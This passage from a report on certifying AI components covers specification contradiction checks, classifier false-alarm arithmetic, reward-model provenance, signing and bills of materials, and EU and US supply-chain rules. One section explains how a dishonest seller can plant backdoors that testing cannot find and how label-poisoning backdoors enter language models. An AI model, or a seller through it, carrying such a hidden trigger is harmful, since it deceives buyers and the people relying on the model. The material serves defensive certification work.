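A certifier who can't promise behavior could still examine the wording. One useful check is for contradictions, and Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, made it fairly precise. They wrote each rule as a condition *P*, which determines when the rule applies, and a requirement *Q*, which the answer has to meet. Two rules of equal rank are inconsistent if, in some possible situation *s*, both apply and no answer *a* meets both requirements:

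$$\exists s:\ P_1(s)\wedge P_2(s)\wedge \neg\exists a\,\big[\,Q_1(s,a)\wedge Q_2(s,a)\,\big]$$

Conflicts between rules of different rank don't count, because the Model Spec already establishes which rule takes precedence. Conflicts also don't count if an example or exception elsewhere in the text resolves them.

Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules from the August 2026 edition of the Model Spec, grouped related ones and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts. For each suspected conflict, Claude had to describe a concrete situation and explain why the surrounding text did not resolve it. Claude reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of the five, a developer's software requests a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate the sentence without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise.

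The search cost $55.62, a tiny amount compared with the cost of a training run. It also avoids a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' approach. Models may disagree because their training differs, even if the text is sound, and a real contradiction can go unnoticed if they all resolve it the same way. But nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed. A certificate could state that a named procedure found no unresolved conflict in a named edition of the specification, which is a weaker claim than saying it is consistent.

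A certifier could also test whether the text is clear enough to answer the questions that matter to a buyer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test based on a constitution. A strong model given the constitution chose the intended answer to 98.3% of 240 questions, so the wording was clear enough for those questions. The developers' own models, with 3 billion weights, scored near 67%. Clear wording evidently doesn't guarantee that a smaller model will act on it.

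That test covers only questions somebody wrote with the constitution in mind. To check coverage, the certifier would need a list of situations from the buyer's field and would look for a rule that decides each one. In the invented case, a certifier checking common questions about medicines would soon have found that the published constitution left the details of medical advice to further guidelines.

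Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make their models follow a specification and report how well they succeed. A seller could help integrators do the same by supplying test prompts and grading notes with the specification. The integrator of model B would then have a ready-made test of how well model B follows it. Guo and Wolfe found that graders were more accurate when they had a short note on what counts as compliance for each prompt, even though the full specification should in theory have been enough.

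### Thresholds and rare harms

A classifier does have outputs of its own, and two rates describe its performance at a given threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful messages it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless messages it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a certificate that gave only one would mean little.

Overall accuracy may not show the effect of this choice. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a safety classifier became more accurate overall when it wrote out its reasoning first. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected only 13.8% of harmful messages with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it. An operator who can't tolerate many false alarms would be better off with the version that doesn't write out its reasoning, despite its lower overall accuracy.

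As an earlier example showed, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harm is. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of messages that are harmful. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of harmful messages and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, instead of the 5% in that example. The table shows the results for a million messages.

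| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the last row, software that cut off every flagged reply would interrupt about 105 harmless ones for each harmful one it stopped. For even half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a certifier would have to run about 30,000 harmless messages through the classifier without a false alarm.

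Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful content than real traffic does. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) includes a test of Llama Guard 3 on 6,361 items, of which 5,761 were harmful. The classifier detected 73.6% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the rest, so 99.3% of its flags were correct. If those rates stayed the same but only one message in a hundred were harmful, about 13% of its flags would be correct.

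*Baszta* (2026) cites similar earlier results from real users in Poland, where only a few percent of messages were harmful. Flags from Bielik Guard, a Polish classifier, were correct 77.7% of the time, compared with 31.6% for another Polish classifier and 11.4% for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Classifiers that flag a broad range of content can do well on a test set with many harmful messages and badly on ordinary traffic. Some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms may have been correct under its own policy, which has categories that the Polish policy lacks.

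### New subjects and languages

Both the share of harmful messages and the two rates change from one buyer to the next. If only the share changed, a certifier could publish the rates and let each buyer do the arithmetic.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports false-alarm rates on a set of legal texts called Cal Bar. Averaged over twelve kinds of risk, Llama Guard 4 flagged 63.0% of the harmless items and Llama Guard 2 flagged 89.6%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and a small ShieldGemma model flagged none of them, but so would a classifier that never flags anything. A law firm that installed either Llama classifier based on a general safety score would probably have removed it soon afterward.

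Finished products can also have trouble with specialised subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute such refusals to the classifier Anthropic added to guard against biological weapons. Claude 4 Sonnet did not have the same pattern of refusals.

When a general language model does the classifying, the integrator's instructions matter as much as the subject. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings of the instructions for a model that looked for one type of malicious prompt. Detection rates ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording with the highest detection rate also led the model to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection.

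The evidence on language is less consistent. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced test messages in 13 language settings, based on 17 regulatory documents from the places concerned. The classifier Qwen3Guard-8B detected 44% of the harmful messages when they were short and direct, but only 4% when they were longer and set in a local professional or official context. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.85 on one older multilingual benchmark and 0.27 on another.

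These drops can't be attributed to language alone. Zhao and colleagues changed the rules and the writing style at the same time, and Qwen3Guard has fixed categories that may not include what a local regulation forbids. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma flagged 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation, 2% of Nepali ones and no Igbo ones. Since it missed nearly everything in English too, these differences are weak evidence, but a certifier still has no good reason to assume that a detection rate measured in English holds in Igbo.

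Image classifiers also perform worse under unfamiliar policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that one, QwenGuard, scored 84.6 on its developers' benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on two other tests.

### Classifiers that read the rules

Classifiers that read their policy as text, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, adapt to a new system to some extent. In the BabelSafe test, gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each message and did far better than the classifiers with fixed categories, but its error rates still differed between the short and longer messages. It detected 94% of the harmful short messages with 27% false alarms, and 72% of the harmful longer ones with almost no false alarms.

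Real policies contain many rules, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *SafePyramid* whether models can apply them together. They wrote 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each and asked 15 systems to identify exactly which rules a conversation had broken. The best system, GPT-5.5, got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when they added exceptions and conditions so that one rule could cancel another, and to 12.9% when they also rewrote the policies with invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data.

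This scoring method is strict. A system that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get all of them right in only 54% of cases, and many operators only need to know whether a message broke any rule. But the decline matters to anyone writing a certificate, because real policies often contain exceptions. For example, a dose that is dangerous for most people may be correct for a hospital patient.

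A classifier may also reach the right verdict without relying on the rules. *LPG* (2026) reports a test in which researchers took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the classifiers again, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. It would therefore often keep enforcing a rule after an integrator had removed it from the policy.

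Training a classifier on more policy texts helps mainly with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policy texts to a classifier's training data raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark from the same domain, but only slightly on two others. A certifier therefore can't approve a rule-reading classifier for every policy a buyer might write. It could certify the classifier together with one fixed policy, or with a family of policies after testing a good sample of them. Adding the deletion test would take little extra work.

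### The more certifiable of the two

Despite these faults, a classifier is closer to a certifiable product than a constitution is. The same classifier file can be used in every system, although its error rates change with the messages it receives. A certifier can run it on labeled messages and count the mistakes without training anything, and an integrator can repeat the test on its own messages before deployment. A certifier can test a constitution only by measuring the behavior of a particular model, and the next integrator will produce a different model.

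A certificate for the constitution could cover its edition, a search for contradictions and a list of situations for which the text gives a definite answer. These claims would remain true after a sale, whether or not a text legally counts as a product. They would help a company choose between texts, but not predict how its assistant will behave.

Besides the version and settings, a certificate for a classifier could give both error rates, with margins of error, for each language and subject that the certifier tested. It should leave out the share of flags that are correct, because that depends on the buyer's traffic. The buyer can estimate that share after installation, to within about five percentage points, by having people check 400 flagged messages chosen at random.

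Missed harms take more work to find. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, somebody would have to read about a million replies to find a hundred of them. The integrator of model B could instead take sound answers about medicines, change the doses to dangerous ones and count how many the classifier catches. That would take days instead of months, and it would have exposed a classifier with no category for incorrect doses. It would reveal less about model B's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot than a deliberately changed dose.

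## What must be recorded about a component's origin and versions?

An integrator that tests a classifier with altered doses will find only the mistakes it thinks to look for. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest seller could hide a defect in a component so well that no practical test would find it, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A buyer therefore also needs to know how the seller made the component, and whether its own copy matches the one the certifier examined.

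### Defects that testing can't find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's answer when an input carries a secret signal. The classifier looks accurate to the bank, but the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantees approval.

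One version of the backdoor works on any model. It relies on *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input on which they differ is as hard as forging a signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs, as an integrator does with a hosted reward model, therefore cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. A tester with the weights might still notice the added signature check.

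Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that a tester cannot detect even by reading all the weights and training data. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, both very different from a modern language model.

A perfect record of the data and code would not reveal that tampering. The record must also include the random numbers, and somebody other than the seller should choose them. Before training begins, a certifier could send the seller a random *seed*, the number from which a computer generates the others. The certifier would then have to confirm that the seller used it, either by repeating the run or by demanding a cryptographic proof, which takes considerably more computing than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such proofs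 suit a company that supplies only computing power. A seller of reward models also supplies expertise, which is much harder to verify.

Inspection is still worthwhile because some backdoors cannot be hidden this well. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, including the rankings that reward models learn from. If training taught the model to recognise a secret signal from 5,000 labelled examples, an investigator with 5,000 such examples can train a detector for it the same way. A signal too complicated to learn would never have entered the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to recover. But the investigator needs examples of the signal, which usually come from attack tests or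 an earlier incident.

Training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) showed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that harmful data with little effect on its own can do damage when mixed with clean data. A certifier who approved each of a seller's data sets separately could miss a harmful combination, so the record should list everything the seller used in a training run.

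### What a reward model inherits

Even an honest seller can pass on traits it didn't choose, because a reward model inherits some from the model it was built on. Malik and colleagues had found that lineage affects how well a reward model trains a target. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it also affects which answers the reward model prefers. They compared the scores that ten leading reward models gave to different one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills".

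The ten models had learned from different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same ranked pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even that many did not bring Qwen-based reward models into line with the other two families. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

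The same difference exists in the base models before anyone turns them into reward models. Write *p* and *q* for the probabilities that two language models give to the same word as an answer. Christian and colleagues compared the models with the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

which is positive when the second model favours the word and close to zero when neither model would use it. With a Gemma 2 model as the first and a Llama 3 model as the second, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings that they tried. An integrator who knows a reward model's base could run this kind of comparison before buying.

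Most of these tests used single words, so they don't show how much the bias would alter a paragraph of medical advice. But the seller can easily record the base model, and integrators can't look for the bias unless they know which model was used.

### Hashes, signatures and build statements

An integrator can use a hash to confirm that its file matches the certified one, but the seller needs to sign the file to show who made it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a widely used signing system. The seller proves its identity by logging in to an account. The software then computes the file's hash, signs it, and enters the signature and the seller's identity in a public log. Anyone can check the entry, and the seller can watch the log for signatures under its identity that it did not make.

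Some large makers already sign their models, including NVIDIA, which signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). Others have found signing harder to adopt. The 17 experienced security practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) described trouble fitting Sigstore into existing systems, worries about privacy and obstacles within their organisations.

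A signature shows who vouches for a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a marketplace for AI agents' add-ons that required no signatures. A security firm identified 341 of 2,857 add-ons there as malicious. Requiring signatures would have tied each add-on to an account, but criminals can also open accounts and sign files.

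A signature also protects only the files it covers. Many people run a *quantised* copy of a model, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. The copy has a different hash, so the original's signature doesn't apply to it. Makers may also sign only the weights, not the templates and settings that come with them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that an attacker can exploit this gap, and says that signing the whole bundle and checking it at run time would close it. This matters especially for a generative reward model, whose template can contain the scoring instructions.

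To find out how the seller made the file, an integrator needs signed statements about each step. In a common format called in-toto, a statement lists the hashes of a step's inputs and outputs and describes how the step turned one into the other. For version 2.1, one statement might connect the raters' choices to a cleaned data set, and another might connect that data set, the base model and the training code to the finished weights. If the hashes match from each statement to the next, nobody replaced a file between steps.

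The seller could still sign a false statement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes some newer systems that make this harder. AIBoMGen creates and signs the record during training. Others, such as Atlas and Laminator, use secure hardware to certify what a computer ran. With such hardware, a seller could prove that its program trained on particular ranked answers, but this would not show whether the raters had preferred correct doses.

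### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* gathers these details into one machine-readable list. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both were originally designed to list software packages. SPDX 3.0 added sections for AI models and data sets, so a seller can state which data a reward model was trained on. CycloneDX has fields for the contents of a model card.

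*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the model's hash, the source of its training data, run-time settings such as quantisation, and a hash of its outputs. It reports 98.7% reproducibility, but the tests were run in a simulated research environment on a cancer-prediction model, which is much easier to rerun than the training of a large reward model.

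*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the links between parts. Each data set, piece of code, configuration and set of weights has its own signed and versioned entry, linked to the entries it depends on. If someone found a fault in a set of ranked answers, a seller could trace every reward model trained on it.

Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX and CycloneDX lack such verifiable links. Their own comparison is somewhat harsh, since both formats can hold hashes and SPDX 3.0 can connect a model to its training data. They also caution that by "trusted" they do not mean "secure". With TAIBOM, a certifier could detect that someone had altered a data set after its owner signed it, but not that the data was harmful from the start.

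### How much makers disclose

All these formats depend on what makers are willing to write down, which so far is not much. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each record for completeness, and the average was 54.3 out of 100. Even that overstates how much was documented, because 20 of the points are for basic items, such as the record's format and serial number, which every record had. Only 39% of the records named a data set, 10% included a safety-risk assessment, and just 211 records had a description that was more than a placeholder. The top score was only 68.7, and the models that received it included a version of ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier.

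The tool probably caused some of the missing information. None of the 97,940 records included an intended use, although many model cards do. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which the tool found the technical paper for the model OLMo 2 but listed the model's energy use as missing, although the paper reports it.

Xu and colleagues searched more thoroughly, looking for evidence on 20 topics, including licensing, privacy and workers' pay, for 26 models that can write code. They scored each topic from 0 to 5 by how specific and checkable the evidence was. Model cards alone averaged 1.77. The average rose to 2.82 when the researchers also read the papers, data set pages and code repositories that the makers had linked. Even then, they found nothing on fair wages for 73% of the models and nothing on working conditions for 85%. A buyer of a reward model might care about both,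 since tired or badly paid raters may rank answers carelessly.

Even a detailed document may describe the wrong version. Xu and colleagues found linked papers that covered a related model or a different release than the one being examined. Makers can also edit a model card without changing the model. A certificate should therefore include hashes of the weights and of the documents the certifier read.

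### A record for version 2.1

A useful record for the reward model in the invented case could fit on one page.

| Entry | Version 2.1 | How a buyer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the 16-bit file; no quantised copies covered | Hash the downloaded file |
| Base model | An open model with 8 billion weights, identified by name, release and hash | Ask an auditor to follow the build statements |
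| Ranked answers | 300,000 pairs from four data sets, each with a hash; 1,200 pairs concern medicines | Ask an auditor to read the data |
| Labelling instructions | Raters chose the clearer and more complete answer; they did not check medical facts | Read the attached instructions |
| Training run | Code version, settings and a random seed from the certifier | Ask an auditor to repeat the run |
| Scoring prompt | A fixed template for question and answer, with its hash | Hash the template |
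| Tokenizer | The base model's own, with its hash | Hash the file |
| Score normalisation | Subtract 4.2, then divide by 2.5 | Score the attached sample answers and compare |
| Target models tested | Model A only, identified by hash; five training runs | Read the certifier's signed report |
| Result | No dangerous dose in 3,000 answers about medicines | Read the certifier's signed report |
| Training limits | PPO; λ of at least 0.1; KL divergence of at most 5; at most 400 steps | Compare with the integrator's training log |
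| Expiry | 12 months after issue, or on withdrawal if earlier | Check the date and the certifier's status page |

The integrator of model B would have learned from this record that raters never checked doses, which should have prompted it to test model B's medical answers before release.

The seller and the certifier should each sign their own entries, so that a buyer can see who vouches for each one. Instead of publishing its ranked answers, the seller can publish a hash of each data set, which commits it to the exact contents without revealing them. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the data on the seller's server is the data it recorded.

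Score normalisation looks like a minor detail, but it changes what the limit on λ means. If the certifier trained with normalised scores and λ at 0.1, the training objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r-4.2}{2.5}\Big]-0.1\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2.5}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-4.2-0.25\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

Unlike subtracting 4.2, dividing by 2.5 affects which model comes out best, because a λ of 0.1 on normalised scores is as strong as 0.25 on raw ones. An integrator who used raw scores and kept λ at 0.1 would weaken the drift penalty by 60% while appearing to respect the limit. Some training algorithms also rescale the scores, which is another reason to name the algorithm.

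A classifier's record would replace the training limits with its thresholds, its policy text, and the languages and subjects the certifier tested. A constitution's record could be shorter, listing the edition, a hash of the text, and any extra guidelines that belong with it. If the seller also made claims about behavior, the record would need to name the models and training method those claims are based on.

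### Which changes should end a certificate

Changing even one weight changes the file's hash, so each changed file is strictly a new component. The certifier then has to decide how much of the evidence for the old version still applies.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Further work before the claims hold again |
|---|---|---|
| The seller corrects the documentation | All of it | Sign a new record |
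| The seller quantises the weights | Origin of the data and base model | Repeat the accuracy test and some of the training runs |
| The seller retrains on more ranked answers | Origin of the older data and base model | Repeat every test |
| The seller changes the scoring prompt, tokenizer or normalisation | Origin of the data, base model and weights | Repeat every test |
| An integrator uses a starting model that is not on the list | Everything about the component itself | Run a relearning test with that model |
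| An integrator lowers λ or trains past the limit | Everything about the component itself | Test at the new settings |
| An integrator later trains the finished model on other data | Everything about the component itself | Test the finished model again |

If the seller changes the component, the certificate shouldn't cover the new version until the further work is complete. If an integrator changes it, the certificate no longer covers that integrator's use but remains valid for everyone else.

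The same rules should apply to upgrades, even if the new version scores better on a benchmark. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, training with the more accurate version of a judge produced a worse writer.

A new target model matters less for a classifier that reads plain text, which can keep its certificate as long as the messages stay similar. But a probe reads the target's internal activity, which any further training could change, so such training should void the probe's certificate until the certifier has tested the two together again.

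To save money, a seller might propose scoring the same 3,000 pairs with both versions and keeping the certificate if the rankings agree. Disagreement would be a good reason to retest, but agreement would be much weaker evidence for keeping the certificate. Even with no reversed rankings in 3,000 pairs, the versions could disagree on about one pair in a thousand, and training could exploit the difference. The result by Goldwasser and colleagues implies that even a huge number of pairs might not be enough if the seller were dishonest.

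### Planned changes in European and American law

Regulators already face the same problem with complete AI systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment, and a customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count.

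The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the agency's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will implement and test them, sets acceptance criteria for the tests, and assesses the changes' benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method and the changes pass their tests.

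The FDA and the AI Act both make planned changes easier, and both require somebody to judge whether an unplanned change is important enough to need a new review. The FDA approves the plan and its tests beforehand. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses its own compliance may be the only one to check its list of planned changes.

A private certificate for a reward model could borrow from both. The FDA's method suits changes by the seller, because nobody can tell whether 20,000 more ranked pairs of answers will change how trained models behave without training a model to find out. The seller and certifier of version 2.1 could agree in advance that version 2.2 may add up to 20,000 pairs from the same sources, on the same base model. The seller would then train model A five times with version 2.2, and the certificate would cover version 2.2 only if 3,000 answers about medicines from each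 run contained no dangerous dose. If any answer did, the seller would have to submit a full application for version 2.2.

Such a plan can't cover an integrator's choice of an unlisted target model, because the seller doesn't control that choice. The European rule for customers is a better guide. An integrator that goes beyond the conditions of use would have to supply the missing evidence itself.

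### Updates to hosted components

An integrator who downloads a reward model can keep using the same version for years, but the provider of a hosted one can replace its weights without telling anyone. If that happens partway through a training run, one reward model scores the early answers and another scores the later ones. The certifier probably won't have tested that combination.

Integrators can watch for this by sending the same 500 answers every day and comparing the scores. Slight differences are normal, since the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. Ordinary retraining would move nearly all the scores and would be easy to notice. A narrow change is harder to catch. If an update affects one answer in 10,000, the chance that a random set of 500 contains at least one of them is

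$$1-(1-0.0001)^{500}\approx 4.9\%$$

The provider can do much more than the integrator. It could give each version a permanent name, return that name with every score, and keep the version available until the certificate expires. It could also include hashes of the weights, the input and the score in each reply and sign the reply, which would give the integrator evidence of what the provider claimed to be running. A dishonest provider could still name one version and run another, unless secure hardware verified which weights were running.

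A sensible rule for certified hosted components would be to give every update a new version name. An urgent security fix could be an exception, as long as the provider announces it immediately and the certifier suspends the affected claims until it has repeated the tests. The British age-check scheme allows 30 days for reporting a major change, which would be too long here because a customer could start and finish a training run before hearing of the update.

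### Notice and withdrawal

A seller can email paying customers when it finds a defect, but it can't contact people who downloaded a free component anonymously. The certifier could maintain a public list of component hashes, each marked as valid, superseded, suspended or withdrawn. An integrator's software could check the list before every training run. "Superseded" should mean only that a newer version exists, so customers don't learn to ignore the warnings.

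The notice must also reach companies further down the supply chain. A company that buys model B may never have heard of version 2.1, so model B's bill of materials should include the reward model's hash. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The requirement generally exempts free and open-source components, whose suppliers are also the least likely to know who uses them.

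Some copies will run where no software checks the list. The expiry date is useful for these copies because it is inside the signed record and can be checked without connecting to the certifier. It can't force anyone to stop using the component, but it prevents an old certificate from looking current.

An integrator's response to a withdrawal should depend on the component. It can replace a faulty classifier quickly, though the new one will need its own thresholds and tests. A reward model affects another model only during training, so deleting version 2.1 afterwards would not change model B. If the certifier finds that version 2.1 rewards answers that confidently recommend dangerous doses, it should say so in the notice and attach questions that expose the problem. Every company that trained with version 2.1 could then test its own model with those questions and decide whether to retrain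 it, add a filter or take it out of service.

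## What have software supply chain rules achieved?

Companies usually build much of their software from parts that other people wrote, and a flaw in one part can reach thousands of products. Governments therefore had to deal with defective components long before anyone sold reward models. After a serious attack in 2020, the United States asked software producers to sign statements about how they worked. The European Union has put legal duties on whoever sells the finished product. A much older scheme certifies encryption software that other companies build into their products, so it has the longest record to judge.

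### Signed forms after SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence inserted hidden code into Orion while SolarWinds was building its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers, including several US government departments, installed them. The signatures were genuine and the files were exactly the ones SolarWinds had released, so a certificate of identity would have been accurate but would not have revealed the hidden code.

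President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that used the government's buying power to improve software security. The order promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), the parts list on which the AI versions are modelled. It also led to a 2022 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending. As Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains, the memo required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using certain software. In March 2024 the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a standard form on which producers confirmed that they protected the systems where they built software, kept records of where components came from and checked for vulnerabilities. Each agency could decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well.

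The form was a producer's declaration about its process. A producer could have an outside assessor check its practices, but the scheme mostly relied on the producer's word. A second memo, in 2023, clarified that agencies needed the form only from the maker of the finished product, not from the makers of its components.

It is hard to tell whether any of this made software safer, since attacks on a supplier's build system are rare and the form was compulsory for less than two years. An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the hackers' code would not have been on the list. SBOMs are more useful after someone discovers a flaw. When researchers found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, in December 2021, companies with a good inventory could search it for the affected programs, while others had to examine their programs one by one.

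On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memos. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the requirements "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* quotes an OMB official who had promised to remove "some very burdensome compliance requirements".

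Vought's memo gave no figures for the form's costs or its lack of benefits, so it is weak evidence that the form had failed, but "unproven" was a fair description. A certification scheme for AI components could easily end up unproven too if nobody measures from the start whether certified components cause less harm than uncertified ones.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form and may require SBOMs in their contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a move away from a standard government-wide approach, so a supplier to several agencies may now have to answer several sets of questions. Sellers of reward models are in much the same position with their customers, which is one reason a shared certificate might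 appeal to them.

A seller of reward models could sign a similar form with few changes, confirming that it protects its training systems and records the source of its ranked answers. The form would give some assurance against tampering, but tampering did not cause the fault in the invented case. Version 2.1 rewarded confident answers because the raters had not checked the doses. A seller with excellent security could have truthfully signed the form for that version.

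The inventory carries over better, but for AI it has to cover the components that shaped a model as well as those that run beside it. Vought advises agencies that want an SBOM from a cloud provider to ask for the parts of the system *as it runs*. For model B, that list would include the output classifier but leave out the reward model, which was used only in training. It would also leave out a constitution if the integrator had used it only in training.

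### European duties for the company that sells the product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which include hardware, software and components sold separately. It places most obligations on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name.

A manufacturer that uses someone else's component in its product must take due care that the component does not make the product insecure, even if the component is free. If it finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell the component's maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product. It must also supply security updates for a support period, normally at least five years, and keep an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct components.

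A product that meets the requirements carries the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the Act provides for stricter assessment of higher-risk ones, such as smart door locks and baby monitors.

Organisations that support open-source software without selling it, such as non-profit foundations, have lighter duties. The Act calls them *open-source software stewards*. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't have to affix a CE mark, and regulators can't fine them for breaches of the Act. A company that uses their software in a product takes on the full duties for that product.

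The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must notify the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that a fuller account, including the severity of the problem and any measures taken, must follow within 72 hours. The main requirements, including the CE mark, apply only from 11 December 2027, so there are less than three months of reporting to judge so far.

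The Act would cover the three AI components unevenly. It defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". A classifier sold with the program that runs it should qualify, but a constitution should not, because it is ordinary text. It is arguable whether a file of reward model weights qualifies on its own. Giving a component away does not by itself exempt its maker, but the Act generally excludes free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise. An integrator could therefore have duties under the Act for an assistant trained with a reward model whose maker has none.

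The definition of a vulnerability, a weakness "that can be exploited by a cyber threat", causes more difficulty. If attackers discovered that a classifier ignores any request written in a certain cipher, that would plausibly count. But Model B gave dangerous doses in answer to an ordinary question, with no attack involved, so its failure would not count and the 24-hour deadline would never have applied. A scheme for AI components would need a wider trigger, such as credible evidence that a certified component rewards or lets through a dangerous kind of answer.

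The duty to report problems to a component's maintainer is probably the most useful part to copy. Sellers of training environments often can't see how their customers use them, as Barber and Denain found, so a seller may have no other way to learn about a fault. If the integrator of model B reported one, the seller could warn everyone else who had trained with version 2.1.

Security updates carry over less well, because a corrected version 2.2 would do nothing for model B.

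### Certified encryption inside other products

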